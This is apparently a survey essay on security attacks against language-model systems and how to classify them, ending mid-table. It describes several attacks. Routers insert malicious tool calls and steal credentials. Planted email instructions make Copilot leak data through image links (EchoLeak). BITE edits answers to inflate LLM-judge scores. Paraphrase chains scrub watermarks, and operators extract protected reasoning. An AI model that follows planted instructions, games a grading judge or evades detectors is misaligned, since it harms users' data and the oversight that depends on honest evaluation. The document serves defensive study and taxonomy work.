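If the router changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in the text, the user will probably notice, and the calendar will still be right. If it changes the day in the tool call instead, the client adds the event on Thursday while the user reads that it is on Tuesday. The client may check the call's format, but the altered call will pass because "Thursday" is also a valid day.

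A coding agent's tool calls run commands and edit files on a developer's computer, so a similar change could install malicious software. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether agents would block malicious tool calls. They ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real programming tasks and had a router insert one of 400 malicious calls into each run. The four insertion methods ranged from crudely replacing the whole answer to regenerating it so that the text and the tool call matched. None of the agents blocked any of the malicious calls.

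Stricter settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode works by instructing the model not to make changes, which has no effect on a call the model never wrote. Some agents have a second model review risky actions, but the review request goes through the same router. Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default setting, which asks a person for approval and might have let a careful user stop some of the calls.

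The user may not notice the attack afterwards either. When Fu and colleagues tested four models with Claude Code, the attacks lowered its success rate on the assigned tasks by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues had a router weaken the security of bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. In 69.0% of cases, the altered fix passed the public tests but failed a hidden security check.

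### What routers on the resale market did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for routers that tamper with answers. They bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley's summary of the full paper, the researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm a command can do. The agent executed every tool call it received, while the sandbox recorded network connections, file changes and unusual processes. The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it had turned a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control.

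Liu and colleagues also sent planted credentials through the routers. These were keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and the private key to a wallet holding less than $50 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. If someone later used a key, the researchers could trace the leak.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
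| Emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

Fu and colleagues later reported that 18 routers misused credentials, presumably adding the wallet theft to the 17 AWS cases. A router steals credentials from the same position it would use to alter answers, but the theft attacks privacy rather than integrity because it leaves the answers unchanged.

Two of the nine routers that injected code were designed to avoid detection. One injected code only after handling 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent was running without asking for approval and the project used Rust or Go. A customer who tried either router briefly would probably have found nothing wrong. Some of the remaining 419 routers may have had triggers that the tests didn't activate, so nine is a minimum.

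The rates were 3.6% for paid routers and 2.0% for free ones, but this doesn't show that paid routers are more dangerous. The paid rate comes from one case in 28, and even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

### Answers, permissions and bills

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). Ten charged less than the official price. The researchers sent the same requests to the relays and to the official APIs, and repeated nearly all the tests 11 to 18 days later.

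In the first round, answer accuracy differed from the official models' at seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Six relays differed in both rounds. At the worst one, Opus 5 answered 41% of the first-round questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official API. The relay could have edited the answers, used a cheaper model or added instructions to the questions, and the test can't distinguish between these.

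The test can also miss a substituted model. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced about a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, and the test detected the difference only 4% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also requested code and installation instructions, and screened 3,332 responses for malicious additions such as misspelt package names and suspicious commands, but confirmed none. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' results. If 2.1% of relays injected code, as in their sample, a random set of 20 would contain no such relay about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues' requests also involved no credentials, long conversations or executed tools, so they would have missed a relay that injects code only during autonomous coding sessions.

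Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the requests had switched tools off. Of the 30 calls, 24 came from one relay. The official APIs returned none, and neither did any relay in the second round. The calls named a dummy tool, and the client didn't execute them. It is unclear whether the relays added the calls or the models produced them despite the setting, but a client that automatically runs the tool calls it receives would have used a tool its user had forbidden.

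An answer also comes with a count of the tokens used, which determines the price. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Two of them counted 4,416 tokens for a question that the official API counted as 36. The relays may have added hidden instructions to the request or changed the count.

Six relays let customers check their balance through the API. Each had charged exactly what its reported token count implied, but one had added thousands of extra tokens per request to that count. Checking a bill against the listed prices therefore wouldn't reveal an inflated count.

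### From resale markets to ordinary deployments

A company that reaches its models through a large cloud provider, or runs a router on its own servers, faces a different risk from someone who buys access from an anonymous reseller. An established company with contracts and a reputation to protect has much less reason to tamper with answers. Most of Liu and colleagues' routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and they didn't test enterprise or invitation-only services. Wu and colleagues chose only relays with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal. Neither sample was random, so neither shows how often routers in general tamper with answers.

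Honest operators still have the same access to answers, and an attacker can take over their routers. In March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, appeared on the site developers install it from. These versions stole credentials. In August, LiteLLM's developers fixed a flaw that had let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. Companies that run their own routers face these risks too.

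Liu and colleagues also set up poorly protected routers as decoys. Other people's traffic soon passed through them, apparently because router operators had begun using the decoys as suppliers. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran without asking for approval, so an altered command could have run immediately. The users could not have known that their requests went through the decoys. People who use these cheap routes may be less cautious than a company's developers, so the share of unsupervised sessions could be lower elsewhere.

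### Checking tool calls before they run

Making the model more robust doesn't prevent these attacks, just as retraining the bank's filter wouldn't protect its verdicts in transit. Fu and colleagues tried four models with Claude Code, and none could prevent the malicious calls, because the router added them after the model had answered.

The client can check each tool call before running it. An allowlist lets commands contact only approved sites and install only approved packages. Alternatively, a separate model can review each call over a direct connection that avoids the router. Fu and colleagues tested both defences on Claude Code. The ranges cover their four insertion methods.

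| Check | Malicious calls blocked | Share of blocked calls that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |

Even the best result left more than a third of the malicious calls unblocked, partly because some of them wrote faulty code into a file. Such calls give an allowlist no site or package to check. The reviewing models never examined edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls.

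An allowlist did much better in Liu and colleagues' tests, blocking every attack and only 1% of harmless commands. Those attacks downloaded files from unapproved sites or installed unapproved packages, which an allowlist is designed to stop. When the researchers tried adaptive attacks, such as putting the malicious file on an approved site, all of them got through.

Connecting directly to the provider removes the router, but the customer then loses the single account, automatic switching between providers and any discount. Direct access may also be unavailable in some regions.

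### Signed answers

A digital signature would let customers keep using a router without trusting it to deliver answers unchanged. The provider signs each tool call *c* with a private key that only it holds:

*s* = Sign(private key, *c*, *n*).

Here *n* is a random number that the client sent with its request. The client runs the call only if the signature *s* matches *c* and *n* when checked with the provider's public key. A router that changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" can't produce a matching signature, and it can't reuse an old signed call because that call was signed with a different random number. Liu and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind in which the signature also covers the model's name and the reason it stopped generating text.

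Luo and colleagues built a similar system, called sign-c, and tested it on an open-source router. Honest routers often change the formatting of an answer, which would invalidate a signature on its exact characters. Sign-c therefore converts the tool call to a standard form before signing it. The client also keeps a record of which connections should carry signatures, so a router can't avoid the check by deleting the signature. Sign-c rejected every altered response and no genuine ones. It increased response time by 0.0167%, or less than two milliseconds for a ten-second answer.

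The main obstacle is that providers have to do the signing. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls in April 2026. Signing also doesn't stop the router from reading passwords or source code in the request, although sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts them.

A valid signature proves only that the tool call came from the provider. If an instruction planted on a web page causes the model to make a harmful call, the provider will still sign it. Signing the token count would likewise prove who reported it, but not that it was correct.

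### Routers in attested hardware

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) present AEGIS, a router that needs no help from the provider. It handles plain text only inside an enclave, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement containing a cryptographic fingerprint of the program in the enclave. The client compares this fingerprint with that of the published code and sends nothing unless they match. The operator can still manage accounts and billing but can't read requests or alter answers.

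In tests, AEGIS blocked altered commands, substituted packages, attacks with hidden triggers, and credential theft, all of which succeeded on an ordinary router. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same software without the enclave. A call to the model takes about a second, so users are unlikely to notice this delay. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes.

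An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is trustworthy, so someone has to read the code. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make reading it practical. When they planted ten faults in a small test version, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. These results are encouraging, but a malicious author would probably hide a fault more carefully.

AEGIS also depends on secure hardware, and researchers have broken into other enclaves by observing side effects of their computations. Even if the enclave stays secure, the operator can see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of an answer, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

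An operator who plans to tamper with answers has no reason to install AEGIS, so AEGIS protects only customers whose software refuses to connect to a router without the right attestation.

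## Attacks that fit two levels or none

A student who paraphrases a chatbot's essay to remove its watermark changes a finished output but keeps its meaning, so the attack is both output-level and semantic-level. Other attacks will also fit both levels because the definitions overlap.

### The objection and a reply

The argument against the three levels runs as follows:

1. "Input" and "output" name the place where the adversary makes a change.
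2. "Semantic" names a condition on the change, which is that the meaning must survive.
3. The place of a change doesn't settle what the change must preserve.
4. Therefore, one attack can fall under "semantic" and also under "input" or "output".

The first two premises follow from the definitions. The third is also hard to deny, since the student could paraphrase the essay or replace it with a different one, and both changes happen in the same place. Anyone who wants three separate levels has to reject the second premise and argue that "semantic" names a kind of place as well:

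1. A model handles content in layers. It receives characters or pixels and computes from them something closer to what the content means.
2. The handling of meaning can fail while the handling of characters works, as when a filter misses a reworded fraudulent message in ordinary letters.
3. Defences for one layer don't protect the other.
4. Therefore, meaning is a layer that an adversary can attack, just as raw input is.

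*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) supports this reply. It argues that sorting attacks by type hides where the defences belong, and offers a proof that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. But Chu's seven layers are mostly parts of an agent system that engineers can separate, such as its memory and its tools. None of the layers is meaning, and a language model has no clear internal boundary between its handling of words and its handling of what they mean.

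Tamber and colleagues tested this more directly by training retrievers, rerankers and reward models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. The training did so little against swapped tokens and inserted sentences that they left it out of their combined training method. This result fits the claim that meaning needs its own defences. However, training against swapped tokens also did little against inserted sentences, and both are input-level attacks. If a new level were needed whenever a defence against one attack failed against another, the input level would have to be split as well.

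An attack can also satisfy a condition on one layer, such as preserving meaning, but exploit a failure in another. Sun and colleagues' strings in code comments, for example, preserved the program's function but worked through strange tokens. Even if meaning is a layer, both inputs and outputs have meaning, so the paraphrased essay still falls under two headings. The reply is a good reason to study meaning-preserving attacks together, but it doesn't make the three levels mutually exclusive.

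The labels "input" and "output" can be ambiguous because one model's output is often another's input. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026), which is about evading detectors of AI-written text, describes paraphrasing generated text as an "input-level" transformation. That is correct for the detector, which reads the paraphrase, but for the chatbot that wrote the text, paraphrasing changes the output.

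### Place and condition

An analyst can manage both problems by first naming a model, then asking where the adversary writes and what must stay the same.

The place is the input if the model has yet to read what the adversary changes, and the output if the model has already produced it. For the condition, let *u* be the original content and *u*′ the altered version:

- **Bounded distance:** *d*(*u*, *u*′) ≤ ε, where *d* measures the size of the change.
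- **Preserved meaning:** *u* and *u*′ mean the same or, for code, do the same.
- **None:** *u*′ may be anything that serves the adversary's goal.

| What must stay the same | Adversary writes in the input | Adversary writes in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded distance | Changing each pixel of a photograph by at most 8/255 | Replacing a limited share of the words in a generated text |
| Preserved meaning | Rewording a fraudulent message | Paraphrasing a watermarked essay |
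| None | Planting an instruction in a web page | Changing a verdict from "fraud" to "legitimate" |

The input and output levels are columns of this grid, and the semantic level is its middle row, so every attack at the semantic level also belongs to a column.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*, provide the example of a bounded change to an output. They replace words in a generated text to lower a detector's score *f*(*Y*′), subject to

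(number of words changed) ≤ ε*m*,

where *m* is the length of the text. With ε = 0.1, a 300-word answer allows 30 replacements. The replacements also have to fit the meaning, so this attack meets two conditions at once. That is no contradiction, because an adversary can have several things to preserve, and an analyst can list them all.

### Paraphrased watermarks

In the grid, removing a watermark by paraphrasing the text goes under output and preserved meaning. Submitting a different essay of equal quality serves the same purpose but goes in the bottom row.

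Repeated rewriting makes it harder to check that the meaning has survived. *Chainwash* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rewrites a watermarked text up to five times, each time starting from its own previous version:

*x*ₕ = *M*(*x*ₕ₋₁, *a*), for *h* = 1 to 5,

where *M* is the rewriting model and *a* is a style, such as simpler or more academic language. With 1,605 texts, four rewriting models and five styles, this produced 160,500 rewrites. Each version may be close in meaning to the one before and still be some way from the original. If every step kept 95% of the content, for example, five steps would keep only 77%. The comparison therefore has to be with the original text.

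### Answers written for a grading model

Developers often have a language model grade the answers of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes one or more samples and a context that includes the grading criteria, and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. A developer who wants a higher leaderboard rank has a motive to write answers for the judge rather than for users.

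In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing an answer's style is enough to raise the score a judge model gives it. Their attack, BITE, starts with a good answer and has 25 rounds to raise its score without access to the judge's internals. In each round, BITE picks one of eight kinds of edit, such as changing the length or tone, and a helper model applies it while keeping the content. The judge scores the new version, and BITE keeps the best versions for later rounds.

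BITE scores each kind of edit by adding its estimated gain, based on earlier rounds, to a bonus for uncertainty, then picks the edit with the highest score. Suppose it has often tried making the answer longer, which has an estimated gain of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.1. It has tried making the answer more formal only once, and that edit has an estimated gain of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.5. BITE picks the more formal version because its score is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the longer one. A poor result will lower the estimated gain for that edit, and a good one will lead BITE to choose it regularly.

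Across five judges, BITE raised the score of more than 65% of answers, typically by one to two points on a nine-point scale. Instructions planted in the answer raised scores by 0.65 to 1.29 points, but Yang and colleagues tried each instruction only once, so the comparison favours BITE.

They also ran the attack on an automated system for reviewing research papers. For comparison, a second version chose its edits at random.

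| Judge | Original score | After random edits | After BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.01 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

For every judge except o3-mini, random edits produced 84–92% of BITE's gain. Most of the danger therefore comes from trying many styles and keeping the best, which takes little skill. Some of the gain may be luck. If a judge's scores vary from run to run, the highest of 25 will be above average even when the text hasn't improved.

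A common defence estimates how much of a score comes from simple features such as length and headings, then subtracts that amount. This defence left the inflated scores almost unchanged. Edits tuned to one judge often failed on another, though, so a developer could make the attack harder by using several judges or keeping the choice of judge secret.

The place of the attack is clear, since the adversary alters an answer after a model has written it. It is less certain that the attack meets the condition. A language model rated most of the edited answers as over 90% similar to the originals, but such ratings can miss real differences. All the judges favoured longer answers, and a longer answer may well explain more, in which case a higher score isn't necessarily a mistake.

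Other attacks on judges drop the condition. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question had an 86.5% win rate on a popular benchmark. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. But in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a model that graded against a rubric rejected over 90% of answers that researchers had replaced with fixed strings, including some that told it to give full marks. Those strings weren't adapted to the grader, so an attacker who adapted them might succeed more often.

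### Questions altered on the way in

The routers that tampered with tool calls changed the model's output, but an intermediary can also change its input. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who adds text to a user's factual question, for example through a malicious browser extension, and never touches the reply. The paper tests three kinds of addition on seven models, using only questions that each model had previously answered correctly.

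| Added text | Average share of answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| An instruction to answer wrongly | 55.3% |
| A false statement about the subject | 42.9% |
| An unrelated fact | 26.3% |

The most vulnerable model, GPT-4o-mini, gave wrong answers 85.3% of the time when it received the instruction, compared with about 42% for the larger GPT-4o. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to corrupt in this way. All seven models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

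In the grid, this is a change to the input with no condition. Fastowski and colleagues explicitly drop the usual requirement that the altered question stay close to the original. The user never sees the altered question, so there is little reason to keep the change small.

The same intermediary could change the answer instead and leave the user with the same falsehood, but the defence depends on where the change is made. A signature on the answer exposes only a change to the answer. To expose a change to the question, it would also have to cover the question as the provider received it. Fastowski and colleagues point out that changing the question also helps the adversary because the falsehood comes in the model's usual style.

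They also tried to detect the attacks from the model's uncertainty about its answer. Detectors trained for one kind of addition had average AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, but a detector for all three reached only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Even the better figures may be too high, because the unattacked examples were all correct answers and the detectors may partly have learned to recognize wrong answers rather than attacks.

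### Prompts written against a detector

A student can evade a detector of AI-written text without editing the essay, by asking the chatbot to write it in an unusual style. Shi and colleagues study this alongside their word replacements. If *X* is the original prompt and *G* the chatbot, the adversary looks for a new prompt *X*′ that gives a low detector score

*f*(*Y*′), where *Y*′ = *G*(*X*′).

The new text doesn't have to mean the same as the old one, but it must still be a plausible answer to the original prompt. This can be checked without comparing the two texts. The grid's conditions all require such a comparison, so the attack goes in the bottom row, and an analyst should note the extra requirement.

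The attack enters through the chatbot's input, but the detector is the model that fails. The chatbot correctly writes the essay in the style the student asked for. To describe the attack fully, an analyst has to name both the model that receives the adversary's input and the model the adversary wants to fail. These are the same model in most attacks on classifiers, so the difference is easy to overlook.

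Naming both levels also helps to predict which defences will work. A chatbot that watermarks its answers will watermark the essay in the new style too, so Shi and colleagues use this method only against detectors that judge by style. An adversary can get round the watermark with what *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) calls a generative attack. The adversary prompts the model for text altered in a reversible way, then reverses the alteration, so the tokens in the final text differ from those that were watermarked. The grid can represent this as two changes, one to the input and one to the output.

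Detectors of style can learn to catch known prompts but can still miss new styles. In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) retrained a detector on texts from the methods that had won a 2025 evasion contest. Those methods then had a fool rate of at most 0.025, where 1 means the detector always takes the text for human writing. But when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in a period style missing from the training data, the rate was 0.80. They added about 1,000 passages of old human prose to the training data to fix this, but the rate rose slightly to 0.85.

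Other detectors without this retraining had an average fool rate of only 0.19 on the same kind of text, but they missed some styles that the retrained detector caught. Using both kinds together would therefore make evasion harder. The tests covered only 20 topics, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Some adversaries run the chatbot themselves and can intervene while it generates text. *EASE* (Zhou, Wong and colleagues, 2026), for example, adjusts the probabilities from which the model picks each token. The grid would need a third column for such attacks.

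### A genuine answer that leaks data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how it worked in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing a planted instruction. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the instruction and puts confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The application automatically tries to load the image, and the request carries the data to the outsider's server. The employee doesn't have to click on anything.

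The attack got past Copilot's filter for planted instructions, its filter for outside links, and its list of approved sites for loading images. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the details became public, and said it knew of no use against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

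The grid puts EchoLeak in the same cell as other planted instructions, because the adversary wrote only in the input and nothing had to stay the same. This is correct but leaves out half of what went wrong. The model produced the link, and the application unsafely loaded the image. If it hadn't, the answer would have stayed on the employee's screen. The grid has no place for this second fault because nobody altered the output.

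OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes this fault as a failure to check and clean a model's output before passing it to other components. The damage can go beyond leaked data. For example, if an application runs generated database commands without checking them, a single answer could delete every table. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user, which means not trusting its output without checking it.

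Unsafe output handling needs its own category. It is a weakness in the application, so it can accompany any attack that influences what the model writes. It can also cause harm without an attacker, if the model writes a destructive command by mistake.

The weakness was known before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same assistant, fixed in July 2024, in which the user had to click on a link that contained hidden data. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its business assistant by no longer displaying links. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's research agent that Amazon's change wouldn't have stopped. The agent itself visited the adversary's address from OpenAI's servers, so the data never passed through the user's browser. Developers therefore have to restrict what an agent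 can contact as well as what an application displays.

### Copying a model by reading its answers

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines model extraction as an attack in which the adversary clones a model by querying it many times and training a new model on its answers. For language models, developers usually call this training method distillation. It is legitimate when a company uses it to make a smaller version of its own model.

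Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach.

Extraction belongs in a separate category for attacks that read a model's outputs without altering anything. The adversary's queries can be ordinary, and every output may be correct and arrive unchanged. Neither of the grid's questions has a useful answer in this case, because there is no original and altered version to compare.

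Extraction also needs different defences, because each query is plausible by itself and a filter that checks one message at a time has little to find. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem, where weak signs accumulate over many requests. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%.

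Some extraction campaigns also include an attack that fits the grid. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who wanted the model's protected reasoning, the internal record of how it works through a task. They manipulated their conversations with the model to make it reproduce that reasoning. In the grid, this is a change to the input with no condition. Training the model to resist such manipulation would protect the reasoning, but the operators could still collect the model's ordinary answers.

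## How published taxonomies classify the same attacks

A taxonomy of attacks is a set of named categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. Researchers use taxonomies to decide whether two results concern the same kind of attack and can be compared. Testers use them to find attacks that no test covers. Security teams use them to assign defences, since attacks in the same category should respond to the same countermeasures. A taxonomy that suits one of these uses may suit the others badly. The best-known taxonomies classify attacks by different criteria, and none combines place and condition as the grid does.

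### What each scheme sorts by

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published an influential early taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), when spam filters and intrusion detectors were typical targets. They sorted attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** Causative attacks interfere with training, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and work on the finished model.
- **Specificity.** Attacks range from targeted to indiscriminate. "Targeted" here means aimed at particular inputs, such as one email, whereas later work mostly uses it for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer.
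- **Violation.** In an integrity violation, harmful input gets through. In an availability violation, the system makes so many errors that it becomes useless.

Papernot and colleagues kept the word "exploratory" but started from the data pipeline, which includes the output. Their table of published attacks on finished models is instead organized by the adversary's knowledge, access and aim, and has no row or column for changed outputs. They describe these attacks as either making the model produce an output the adversary chose or gathering evidence about the model. A router that edits a correct answer does neither, so output tampering has no place in their classification even though it is part of their attack surface.

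The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by five criteria: the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of its life cycle, and the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities it lists for attacks on predictive systems cover training data, labels, the model, its source code, its inputs and the ability to send queries, but not control of the outputs.

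One published taxonomy groups attacks by the attacker's goal and gives each a reference code. Indirect prompt injection has the same code under availability, integrity and privacy, but model poisoning appears in four places under three different codes. Counting the codes would therefore overestimate the number of distinct attacks.

OWASP's 2023 draft list of ten machine-learning risks mixes methods with stages and consequences, so some entries overlap. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) describes both "transfer learning attack" and "model skewing" as corrupting the data a model learns from, the first when an engineer adapts an existing model and the second through user feedback. This overlap matters little for raising awareness, but it makes the list a poor tool for counting or comparing attacks.

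The OWASP AI Exchange's matrix is more systematic. It sorts threats first by what they harm and how (for example, the integrity of the model's behaviour), then by the part of the system the adversary attacks.

### Attacks as games

Cryptographers define security through a game between an adversary and a system. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, apply this method to classifiers, chatbots and agents. Their game has five steps:

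1. The system trains a model. If the rules allow it, the adversary can alter the training data.
2. The adversary may get to see the finished model or send it queries, again depending on the rules.
3. The adversary chooses a prompt. With a further permission, they also choose the context, which includes retrieved documents and the output of tools.
4. The model computes a result.
5. The adversary wins if φ(prompt, context, result) = 0.

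The function φ is 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. An extra rule excludes trivial successes, such as training a model to output the claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. In this scheme, the adversary's permissions largely determine the kind of attack.

Even a model that nobody attacks makes mistakes. If it gives an acceptable result with probability *p* in the absence of an adversary, the adversary's advantage is

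Adv = Pr(adversary wins) − (1 − *p*).

If a model normally fails 5% of the time and an adversary can make it fail 60% of the time, the adversary's advantage is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. A system is secure to level ε if no adversary with realistic computing power has an advantage above ε.

A definition like this makes proofs possible. For example, Villa and colleagues prove that if a model that proposes answers and a second model that accepts or rejects them are each secure for their own part of a goal, together they meet the whole goal. The theorem has limited practical use because it assumes a secure filter, and adversaries have repeatedly got past the filters researchers have tested. Also, nobody can write a program that computes φ, which stands in for human judgment, as the reference judge does in the definition of a meaning-preserving attack.

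### Five attacks in six schemes

Suppose an adversary does each of the following:

- changes the pixels of a photograph slightly, so that a classifier misreads a stop sign
- rewords a fraudulent message, so that a filter passes it
- plants an instruction in a web page, so that an assistant forwards an invoice
- rewrites a chatbot's essay, so that a detector misses the watermark
- changes a filter's answer from "fraud" to "legitimate" on its way to the bank's software

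The table classifies these attacks using each scheme's definitions. Most placements are inferences from those definitions, since no scheme explicitly covers all five attacks.

| Scheme | Image perturbation | Paraphrase | Planted instruction | Scrubbed watermark | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Exploratory, integrity | Exploratory, integrity | Exploratory, integrity | Only as an attack on the detector | No place |
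| Papernot and colleagues (pipeline) | Input | Input | Input | Output | Output |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Evasion | Evasion | Indirect prompt injection | No entry | No entry |
| OWASP's 2023 list | Input manipulation | Input manipulation | Input manipulation | Doubtful | Output integrity attack |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Evasion | Evasion | Indirect prompt injection | No row | Generic runtime threats |
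| Villa and colleagues | Chosen prompt | Chosen prompt | Chosen context | Only as an attack on the detector | No move |

All six schemes group the image perturbation with the paraphrase, because none has a category for changes that preserve meaning. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial examples as similar to the original and give distance as one way to measure similarity, so similarity of meaning could also count. The game defined by Villa and colleagues doesn't include the original input, and the adversary can submit any prompt, which corresponds to the unconstrained rule set of Gilmer and colleagues. Cleaning up the input does nothing against a fluent paraphrase, but a security team that used any of these schemes to assign defences might expect one countermeasure to stop both attacks.

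Planted instructions have their own category in the NIST index and the AI Exchange, but not in the schemes from 2006 and 2016. The earlier authors had no reason to separate them from other inputs, because spam filters and image classifiers don't follow instructions. The newer schemes differ in how they classify the attack's goal. Vassilev and colleagues list it under availability, integrity and privacy, whereas Villa and colleagues' table of attacks lists prompt injection under confidentiality alone. The broader listing fits the evidence better, because a planted instruction can make an assistant give a false summary without revealing anything confidential.

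Watermarked text is an output of the chatbot and, once scrubbed, an input to the detector, so the attack's classification depends on which system counts as the target. As an attack on the detector, scrubbing resembles evasion, but it fits the NIST taxonomy imperfectly because the taxonomy covers attacks on machine-learning systems and a green-list detector only counts tokens. An attack on a neural network that decodes image watermarks would fit better.

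The schemes differ most on the altered answer. Judging by its index and table of contents, the NIST taxonomy has no category for tampering with delivered outputs or for removing watermarks, though the text may mention them in passing. The altered answer is probably missing because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That is reasonable, since signing a verdict requires no knowledge of machine learning, but a company that used only this index to plan its defences would miss the attack. This doesn't explain why watermark scrubbing is missing, because the student doesn't break into any platform.

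OWASP's documents differ on how to classify attacks that alter a model's answer. Its 2023 list has an entry for them, but the AI Exchange's matrix has no row for them, so they fall under generic runtime threats there. The Exchange's list of defences does include "runtime model IO integrity", which protects a running model's inputs and outputs, so readers will find the problem more easily by starting from the defences than from the threats.

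Villa and colleagues mention an attacker who alters an AI's output as an example of an integrity violation, but the adversary in their game cannot act after the model has computed its result. The game could let the adversary replace the result just before φ judges it. It would then also need a step in which the recipient checks a signature and rejects altered results, because otherwise the adversary would win every time, whatever the model did.

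### A matrix for finding gaps

*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a May 2026 study by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorts 2,521 groups of attacks on language models into a taxonomy and uses it to find what existing benchmarks leave untested. The researchers started with 932 papers, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks, and then merged the duplicates.

Names had to be merged because researchers use so many for the same method. GCG, the gradient method for generating jailbreak strings, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another jailbreak method, appears under 11 names in 259 papers. Searching for one name would miss relevant results, and counting names would overstate how varied the field is.

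The researchers grouped the attacks into 507 types and placed each type in a matrix, with the adversary's targets as rows and techniques as columns. Each technique is defined by the defence it gets round. Obfuscation, for example, covers attacks that would fail if the model could decode every disguised form of text. The table shows the number of attack types in each cell, with an asterisk if at least one of three major benchmarks runs tests in that cell.

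| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, sound or video | Planted instructions | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
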